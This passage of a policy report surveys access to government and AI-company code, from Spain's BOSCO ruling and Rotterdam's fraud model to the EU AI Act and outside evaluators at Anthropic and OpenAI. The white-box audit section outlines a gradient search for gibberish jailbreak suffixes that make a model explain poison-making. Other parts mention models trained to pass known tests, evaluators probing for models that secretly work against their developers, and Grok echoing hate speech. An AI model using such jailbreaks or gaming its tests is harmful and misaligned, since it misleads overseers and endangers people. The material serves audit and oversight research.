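The judgment ordered the ministry to give Civio the code but set no deadline. Civio wrote in its 2025 annual report that it was still waiting at the end of the year, and it made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) announced a €25,000 grant for Civio to record which Spanish authorities were failing to follow the ruling and to prepare new cases. It did not mention any delivery of the code. Civio's published case file, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, includes the two documents released after the 2019 decision but not the source code. So there is no sign that anyone outside the government has checked BOSCO's code against the law.

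Such delays are fairly common in Spain. Civio counted 1,266 transparency rulings that authorities had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them in central government. Authorities rarely face consequences for ignoring such rulings, so a requester who wins the right to see code may get it only if they can afford to go back to court.

Even if the ministry delivers the code, it might not become public. The judgment gives Civio access, and if the ministry imposes the confidentiality terms the court suggested, Civio may be able to report errors but not show the lines of code that cause them. The ruling is also narrower than some descriptions of it, such as Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), which says that any public algorithm affecting people's rights must be transparent. The court did demand transparency for such systems, but said only that this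 may sometimes require access to source code.

Courts elsewhere in Europe do not have to follow it. FSFE gives the example of a Dutch volunteer who asked for the code of the app that streams parliamentary debates, because he could not run the app on his devices. He went to court and lost.

### Rotterdam's learned model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a very different kind of program to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. A machine-learning model gave each person a risk score based on 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, language skills, and caseworkers' opinions of their behaviour. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions. A training program derived these questions from the records of 12,707 earlier investigations, without any official writing them.

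Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, negotiated with the city under Dutch information law and obtained the code, the finished model and the training data. It published the results with WIRED in March 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

The journalists rebuilt the system on their own computers and tested it in two ways. They compared the scores of different groups in the data, such as men and women, and they changed one characteristic at a time in individual profiles. If a profile's score rose when they changed only the person's sex from male to female, the model rated women as more suspicious than otherwise identical men.

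The score rose in that test. The model also gave higher scores to parents, young people and people who struggled with Dutch. Ethnicity was not among the 315 inputs, but many concerned language, which can stand in for ethnicity. A person whose language answers were typical of a migrant was about twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person who spoke fluent Dutch. The model was little better than random selection at finding fraud.

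A higher score for a group does not by itself prove discrimination, since the group might break the rules more often. But the training data could not show that it did, because the records covered people the city had already chosen to investigate. The model may therefore have learned whom officials used to suspect.

The code alone revealed some faults. For example, caseworkers could write comments about a person, and the program turned a comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so praise counted the same as criticism. But the journalists couldn't tell from the code what the model did with that 1, so they also needed the finished model. They needed the data to build realistic profiles, compare groups, and see whose cases the model had learned from.

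A Spanish authority with a model like Rotterdam's might therefore release its source code under a ruling like the one on BOSCO and still leave readers unable to find the bias. If readers also asked for the training data, the court's answer on privacy would no longer apply, because those records describe real welfare recipients.

### Private companies' trade secrets

Copyright survives publication, so Spain would still own BOSCO's code if everyone could read it. A trade secret, however, has legal protection only while it stays secret, and a single leak can end that protection permanently. A company that has spent years on a program may not be able to recover the loss from whoever leaked it.

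The American company Cybergenetics made this case for TrueAllele, its DNA-matching software, in *State v. Pickett*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in February 2021. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. Police had found a gun and a ski mask nearby that carried mixed DNA from several people. The state laboratory's usual methods could not separate the mixtures, so prosecutors turned to TrueAllele. The software tries many combinations of genetic profiles that could have produced a mixture, and calculates how much better the evidence fits if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did.

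Pickett's lawyers wanted their expert to read the source code before a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough to present to a jury. The company had several good arguments against this. Disclosure would let rivals benefit from its work. Its mathematical methods were already published. Laboratories had tested the program on samples from known contributors, which is arguably a better test of its accuracy than reading the code. And if courts kept exposing companies' secrets, companies might stop offering such tools to the police.

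Cybergenetics offered a supervised inspection, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would have to accept $1 million in liability if the code leaked. The company also said that a full reading was impractical because the program's 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. That argument is weaker now that an AI model can search a program five times as long, such as Grok Build, within hours, though such a search is far less thorough than a line-by-line check.

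The appeals court agreed that the code deserved protection but not that this justified withholding it. It ordered the prosecutors to give the defence the code and related records, such as bug reports and change logs, under a protective order. Such an order restricts who may see material and what they may do with it, and anyone who breaks it can be punished. Each defendant must show a particular need for the code, and judges should consider how specific the request is, what experts say in support, and how well an order could protect the company.

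The court did not accept the laboratory tests as a substitute for reading the code, because a program can pass many tests and still fail on an unusual sample. Experience with similar software supported this reasoning. A defence expert who read the code of New York City's own DNA program found that it dropped some data from its calculations in a way users might not notice. In an earlier New Jersey case, *State v. Chun* (2008), experts who read the code of a breath-alcohol tester found a programming error that could give a wrong result when a driver gave a third breath sample.

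Other American courts have accepted the argument for secrecy. A California appeals court refused a defendant TrueAllele's code in 2015 because he had not shown a specific need for it. New York's highest court allowed TrueAllele evidence in 2022 although the defence had never seen the code. These courts put more trust in the validation studies. Requiring a specific need is a problem because a defendant may have to suggest what is wrong with a program before he is allowed to see its code.

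Protective orders also keep people outside the case from learning what experts find. The expert who examined New York's DNA program could not at first tell the public what he had found, even though the city had used the program in many other cases. The news organisation ProPublica asked the judge to lift the order, and published the code in 2017 after she agreed. If she had refused, other defendants might never have learned about the dropped data.

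### A right to an explanation

European data protection law gives people subject to a fully automated decision a separate right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused to give a customer in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her little information and cited trade secrecy. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was good.

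The court held that the firm had to explain, in terms she could follow, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with a longer payment history.

The Spanish judges had found that an explanation of BOSCO was not enough without the code. The EU judges found that disclosing an algorithm would not be enough if the person affected received no explanation. These positions are compatible because the requests had different purposes. Civio wanted to know whether a program applied the law correctly to everyone, while the Austrian customer wanted to understand and challenge one decision about herself. An explanation of her case would not necessarily reveal an error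 that affected thousands of others.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would expose a company's trade secrets. The EU court held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance like this, but it also did not require the firm to show the customer everything. If the firm believes that the information contains a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

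This protects the company better than the order in *Pickett*, where the other side's own expert reads the code. It is a weaker check, though, because the customer has to rely on an official who may have less time and technical skill than her own expert. The official can still compare the firm's explanation with how it actually calculated her score, which she cannot do herself. Some regulators also have a statutory right to demand source code, even without a complaint.

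## What the EU and the United States can require companies to show

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets regulators demand the source code of some AI systems, but only as a last resort. The United States has no comparable federal law, but its government asks companies that want to sell it AI for system prompts and similar material. Bills before Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Trade agreements restrict some demands for code in both the EU and the United States.

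### Source code as a last resort

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding on welfare benefits. The developers of these systems ("providers" in the Act) must meet requirements including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. To enforce these requirements, each member country appoints market surveillance authorities, the type of regulator that also checks whether toys and machines on sale are safe.

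An authority would normally start with documents. Under *Article 21*, a provider that receives a reasoned request must hand over the documentation needed to show that its system complies. It must also give access to the system's automatic logs, if it controls them. The current text of *Article 74* also gives the authority full access to the data sets that the provider used to train, validate and test the system, where appropriate through an API or another remote connection.

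Article 74(13) covers source code. The authority must give reasons for its request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
- Testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

The New Jersey court in *State v. Pickett* did not accept tests as a substitute for reading the code. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a regulator whose tests find nothing wrong would struggle to justify a request for the code, even if the code contained a rare error. The regulator could argue that its tests were insufficient because they could not detect that kind of error, but the Act does not define how much testing is enough.

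Article 74(13) also doesn't mention weights, though another part of the Act covers them. An independent body must certify some high-risk systems before they go on sale, and as a last resort it can get access to the trained model and its relevant parameters. A provider could therefore argue that lawmakers deliberately left weights out of Article 74(13). If that argument succeeded, the authority couldn't use the article to examine the most informative part of a learned system like Rotterdam's fraud model. It could still look for bias by testing the finished system and studying its training data, which is much of what the journalists in Rotterdam did.

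Companies cannot refuse a valid request on grounds of trade secrecy, but Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for what is strictly necessary, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The public would therefore learn the regulator's conclusions without seeing the code.

### Why there have been no demands yet

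No authority can yet make a valid demand under Article 74(13), because the requirements it would check do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They did not change Articles 74, 78 or 92.

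Even then, many systems will be exempt. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

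It is unclear what counts as a significant change in the design of an AI service. Replacing the model probably counts, while adding a few lines to the system prompt probably does not. Yet xAI said that a few stray instructions were enough to make Grok join in with hate speech. A vendor could therefore change its tool's behaviour substantially through the system layer and still argue that the design had not changed significantly.

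### General-purpose models and large platforms

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has its own AI regulator, the AI Office. Since the Omnibus, this office alone supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, which would cover ChatGPT and the Claude apps. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X.

The office has the same right to source code as a national authority, and it can use that right through a simple request or a formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but it risks a fine if it replies with false information. A formal decision is binding, and the office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The office can also inspect a company's premises and order the company to preserve documents and to "provide access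 to, and explanations relating to" its AI systems. The power to order access is broad and might cover system prompts, routing rules and even weights. A company would probably object if the office used this power to avoid the two conditions on source code.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the provider's documents do not show whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". When investigating systemic risk, it does not have to exhaust other tests first, so it can obtain a frontier model's code more easily than a national authority can obtain a hiring tool's.

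MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that the draft procedural rules for these evaluations also covered model weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to announce its requests, so it could have asked for a model's code without outsiders knowing.

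The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms, has given the Commission similar powers over the largest platforms for longer. Article 40 requires a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommendation system on request, and lets approved researchers apply for data to study systemic risks. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to a platform's databases and algorithms. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and recent changes to it, and told X to preserve records of further changes until the end of that year. These records could show when X changed a setting and perhaps why, which outsiders often can't tell from its published code. But the Omnibus's introductory text allows regulators to use information obtained under either the Digital Services Act or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the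 company agrees, so documents about X's feed might be of no use in an AI Act case about Grok.

### What American agencies ask vendors for

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok generated posts praising Hitler, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

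The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) lets vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the model's "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". It also tells the government's budget office to avoid requiring disclosure of model weights where practicable. A vendor could keep a slanted instruction and still satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing it. The line about biased media that xAI published in July 2025 might have met that principle, although it could still have failed the one on truth-seeking. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's worst posts could not have been defended in this way, because xAI had not published them.

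The budget office's director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out what agencies should request. For every language model they buy, they must ask for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a card summarising the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way to report biased or untruthful answers

Large developers generally publish most of this already, so the minimum will seldom tell an agency anything new.

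System prompts are on a second, optional list, for agencies that decide they need more information because of how they plan to use a model. The list also includes the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, any training done outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Vought also notes that agencies often buy AI through resellers, in which case what they can learn depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate.

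Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Unless the budget office extends it, the guidance expires in December 2027, just as the EU's rules for hiring systems are due to begin.

### How two agencies applied the guidance

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, contains a finished contract clause requiring a vendor to provide, on request, information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. A vendor could argue that a summary meets this requirement, but a summary might well have omitted the 25-word cap that made Claude Code worse.

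The Energy clause also requires advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation, if the changes are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. It does not mention changes to the system prompt, although some of these would presumably count as changes to safety policy. Companies also cannot give advance notice of changes they make by accident, such as when an update added old instructions to Grok's input.

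If a vendor breaks the clause and does not fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. For now, the clause does not apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run nearly all of its national laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed a more ambitious clause in March. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required AI systems to show which model had handled a request and why. It would also have let the government run its own automated tests at any time on the live system, as configured for government users. Vendors would have had to report a change within seven days of finding that it had materially increased bias or weakened safeguards. These terms come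 closer to addressing routing and silent updates than the Energy clause does, because they cover the running service as well as the vendor's description of it.

Industry objected, and GSA published a new draft of its proposed AI contract clause in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), vendors would not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. Before ending a contract over bias, the government would have to give the vendor written notice and enough information to understand the finding.

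| Item | Budget office guidance | Energy clause | GSA drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Agencies may ask for it | A description, on request | March: documents on the system's "logic, and operational parameters" |
| Tests for bias | Agencies may ask for results and methods | The vendor repeats its tests every year | March: the government may also run its own |
| Changes | Agencies should consider asking for updated documents | Notice before material changes | March: notice within seven days of finding a harmful change |
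| Weights | Avoid asking where practicable | Not mentioned | June: no duty to disclose |

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, still objected to the June draft. It argued that a company that builds on another firm's model cannot force that firm to reveal how the model works. Vought's guidance also recognises this difficulty. The alliance also wanted agencies to use widely available tests instead of their own undisclosed ones. Vendors would find that fairer, but they could also prepare their models for tests they knew in advance.

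Hickok (2026) criticised the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must include the new terms in new contracts, but only have to add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable".

None of this gives the public a right to see anything. Vendors disclose information to the agency, and GSA's March draft would have barred the government from sharing confidential documents unless a law required it.

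### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some governments have demanded source code from foreign companies as a condition of entering their markets. In 2014, China drafted rules that would have required suppliers of banking technology to hand over their code. Companies feared that their code would reach local competitors, and many trade agreements now restrict these demands.

| Agreement, with year it took effect | What a government may not demand | What it still may demand |
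|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific (CPTPP), 2018 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Code of software for critical infrastructure; changes to code so that it complies with the law |
| US-Mexico-Canada (USMCA), 2020 | Source code of any software, or algorithms expressed in it, on the same condition | Code or algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case |
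| EU-UK, 2021 | Source code, whether or not market access depends on it | Code that courts, competition authorities or online safety regulators require |
| EU-New Zealand, 2024 | Source code, as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | Code to check compliance with the law, before or after sale, including rules against discrimination and bias |

The Trans-Pacific agreement protects the least software but has no express exception for regulators who are investigating a company. Regulators may not need one, because a request during an investigation is arguably not a condition of selling the product. A law that required every vendor to file its code before selling its product would be much harder to defend.

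The US-Mexico-Canada agreement protects more, including algorithms, which it defines as a "defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". On a broad reading, this could cover a detailed description of how a program ranks job applicants, as well as the code itself. The agreement has an explicit exception for regulators, but only for a specific investigation, inspection or similar proceeding. Canada could demand the code of an American hiring tool it suspected of bias, but to review the code of all such tools every year, it would have to argue that each review was a specific inspection.

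The New Zealand agreement would allow such reviews much more clearly, since it explicitly mentions bias and lets regulators examine code before a product goes on sale, without suspecting wrongdoing. Not all newer agreements follow this pattern. The EU's agreement with the UK took effect only three years before the New Zealand one, but its exceptions do not clearly cover a regulator investigating bias in hiring. The regulator would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to secure compliance with other laws.

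The American government has also had doubts about these clauses. In October 2023 it withdrew support for a similar rule in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted to leave room for regulation at home. The text negotiators published in 2024 had no source-code clause.

The negotiators of these trade agreements were thinking mainly of ordinary software. Model weights aren't written as code, and a system prompt is usually plain English, so neither is clearly source code. A government could probably demand both without breaching most of these clauses, though a company might argue that a long, detailed prompt is an algorithm. The CPTPP and the USMCA also exempt government purchasing from their digital trade rules, so those rules don't limit what agencies can ask vendors to disclose.

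### A hiring tool suspected of bias

Suppose that in March 2028 several women complain to a national equality body, which handles discrimination cases, that an AI hiring tool keeps rejecting them because they took time off to raise children. A small firm sells the tool. Its program extracts the dates and job titles from each CV, sends the text to another company's language model with a system prompt, and ranks applicants by combining the model's scores with its own calculations.

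Under the Omnibus, the equality body would ask the market surveillance authority for the documents it needs, and the authority would get them from the firm if it did not already have them. The equality body would keep any powers it has under other laws to question the firm directly.

The authority could ask for the technical documentation and the logs, although the employers using the tool might hold some of the logs. If the documentation included the system prompt, and the prompt contained an instruction to prefer "continuous employment", the authority might not need to investigate further.

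If the documents did not explain the rejections, the authority could ask for the firm's data sets and for access to test the tool. It might submit 1,000 pairs of invented CVs, each pair identical except for a two-year gap in one CV. If the CV with the gap ranked lower in 900 pairs, the authority would know that the tool penalised gaps, but not whether the model or the firm's own program caused this.

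The firm would probably know little about the model it rents. If the authority had tried everything appropriate to get information about the model and failed, it could ask the AI Office for it under Article 75, and the office would have 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant. The authority could also send the same CVs directly to the model, using the firm's system prompt.

Whether the authority could demand the source code would depend largely on the results. If the model gave lower scores to the CVs with gaps, the problem would be in the prompt or the weights, and the firm could reasonably argue that the authority did not need its code. If the model scored both versions equally, the fault would probably lie in the firm's program, which might, for example, count a gap as missing information and deduct points. The authority would then have a strong case for reading the code, because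 its tests would have located the problem but not its cause.

Several things could stop the investigation before that point. If the firm had launched the tool before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design, the high-risk rules would not apply, and the women would have to rely on discrimination law and their right to an explanation under data protection law. The firm might also claim that its tool was not high-risk because it performed only a narrow preparatory task. But that exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly does so. If the firm belonged to the same group as the company that built the model, the national authority would have to refer the case to the AI Office, which could take up to four months to say whether it would act.

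The firm's nationality would matter less than the trade agreements might suggest. A British firm could complain that the EU-UK agreement did not clearly allow the request. But private companies cannot enforce that agreement themselves, so the firm would have to persuade the British government to start a dispute with the EU over one hiring tool. An American firm would not have that option, because the EU and the United States have no trade agreement with a source-code clause.

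In the United States, the purchasing rules would help only if a federal agency were buying the tool. The Energy Department, for example, could ask about the tool's system prompt, require tests for demographic bias and withhold payment until the vendor fixed any problem. Job applicants rejected by a private employer that used the same tool could not use those rules, and the department would not have to tell them what it had found.

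## Outside evaluators with private access

A company can also let a few outsiders see what it withholds from the public, on terms it negotiates with them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

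### What the companies wanted

The companies worried about trade secrets, especially that evaluators working in their offices might take what they learned to a rival. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at the same time. If that ban applied to whole organisations, it would affect METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models and has since made agreements with both companies.

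Another person told Reuters that a company's most valuable secrets can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, competitors would be interested in how much AI has sped up a company's research, but this information also matters to anyone worried about losing control of AI.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while firms new to its models must let it review and approve their writing until they know the models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually cuts confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large.

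METR (2026) said at the start of its June post evaluating OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

At least one earlier company review of an evaluator's report changed little. METR assessed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight gpt-oss models. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI asked for one material edit, the removal of a reference to an unpublished draft, and that the conclusions stayed the same. But an evaluator who knows the company's lawyers will read a report may leave things out from the start.

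### What deeper access can find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. A language model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor can prove a fault exists by finding an example but can't show that there are no others. A company that knows the tests can also train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. For this reason, the paper *Position* (2025) argues for mutual privacy, in which both the evaluator's tests and the company's model stay secret.

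Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, but complies if a particular string of gibberish follows the request. Guessing the string is hopeless. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 text pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 pieces.

An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which indicates how small changes to the input would change the output. She starts with any 20 pieces of text and uses the gradient to pick replacements that are likely to make the model comply. She tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. Casper and colleagues say that black-box searches would probably miss such strings entirely. An auditor without the weights can instead run the search on an open-weight model and try the resulting string on the commercial one. This worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. But some strings work on only one model, and an attacker who stole that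 model's weights could find them.

White-box access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access she can only compare its answers, but with white-box access she can also train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The classifier will usually succeed, though, because a capable model usually represents a user's politics internally whether or not it panders to them.

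A third white-box method is to train the model a little further on a few harmful examples. If a dangerous ability quickly returns, the company's safety training had hidden it without removing it.

An auditor can also find problems by reading a company's internal documents and training data. If she learns that the company trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, she knows which biases to look for. She can check the training data for illegal or copyrighted material, and if she has the company's own test results, she doesn't have to repeat its work.

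Some facts are about the company and wouldn't appear in the model. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. There it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the company had already passed its own early-warning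 threshold.

Evaluators often get something between black-box and white-box access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. Such a version would let a tester distinguish the model's own behavior from the effects of the filters, which ordinary black-box testing can't do. METR did not list the weights among what it received.

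### Theft, cost and the case for testing from outside

The main objection to deeper access is that it could help someone steal a model. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. This is difficult because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Leaks could be penalized under contracts and professional rules, as they are in financial auditing.

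The paper adds that a company's own researchers may be a greater risk than auditors, since rivals regularly try to hire them. That seems right for know-how, but evaluators are also targets for hackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Deep access also takes a lot of skilled people's time. The company has to build secure tools and answer questions, and the evaluators may have to work on site for months. Testing through an ordinary API takes much less time, and many more people can do it.

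*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it works with any kind of model, carries fewer risks, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage is considerable. An auditor who had studied only Grok's weights in July 2025 would have missed the eleven outdated instructions that xAI blamed for the bot's worst posts, because they came from code outside the model. Anyone who read Grok's replies could see that something was wrong. cereblab likewise discovered Grok Build's uploads without help from xAI. Casper and colleagues themselves note that some of the most effective attacks on language models were prompts written by hand.

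Still, companies have an interest in recommending the weaker form of access. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The Act requires regulators to exhaust other tests before reading source code, which is close to Google's position.

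### What a reader can conclude from an audit

Auditors find different faults with different kinds of access, so Casper and colleagues want them to state what they could see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and his co-authors turn this into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with some private information, and have to trust much of what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more information, examine how the company is run as well as its models, and rely less on what it tells them. The paper proposes this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the higher levels, auditing becomes continuous, and by level 4 it should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Some of the technology for this doesn't exist yet.

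A reader can therefore infer from a clean level 1 report only that competent outsiders found nothing seriously wrong in what the company showed them. At level 2, the reader can also infer that the company's claims match its internal records. A clean report would have to be near the top of the scale to be good evidence that the company had hidden nothing important. Even then, the findings apply to the model the auditors examined, and Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders can't confirm that customers get the same model.

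The scale measures how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so a level 2 audit might conclude that a company is taking serious risks. After seeing private material, METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay proposed that every leading AI company give a resident team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said that Anthropic would start doing this without waiting for other companies.

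In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

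OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that are more detailed than those METR described in June. Earlier in the year, OpenAI gave one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, three weeks to stress-test its internal monitoring system.

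| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | What the company can do to the report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | The model with and without some safeguards, its raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Approve or reject the whole post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact anything that isn't already public | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
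| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff who can explain them | Request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but it could keep an employee's warning out of the report.

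Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI gives each group only the access it thinks that group's assessment needs.

### Verdicts without the evidence

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

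Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That report was about whether AI agents might escape their developers' control, which is less commercially sensitive than the speed of a company's research.

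The certificates that Lin and colleagues proposed for system prompts would also give the public a verdict without showing them the prompt. But auditors could check a prompt against fairly clear rules, whereas METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Other experts can't help resolve that uncertainty if they can't see the evidence.

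In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. She supports outside evaluation but thinks talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant's verdict is useful to people who haven't seen the books because accountants share rules about what counts as a profit or a debt. AI evaluators don't yet have such rules, and developing them will be harder if most of the evidence stays private.

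### Who chooses, pays and can say no

Other critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticism of the February report suggests that these ties don't stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic in public, but they could still influence which questions it asks, which would be much harder to notice.

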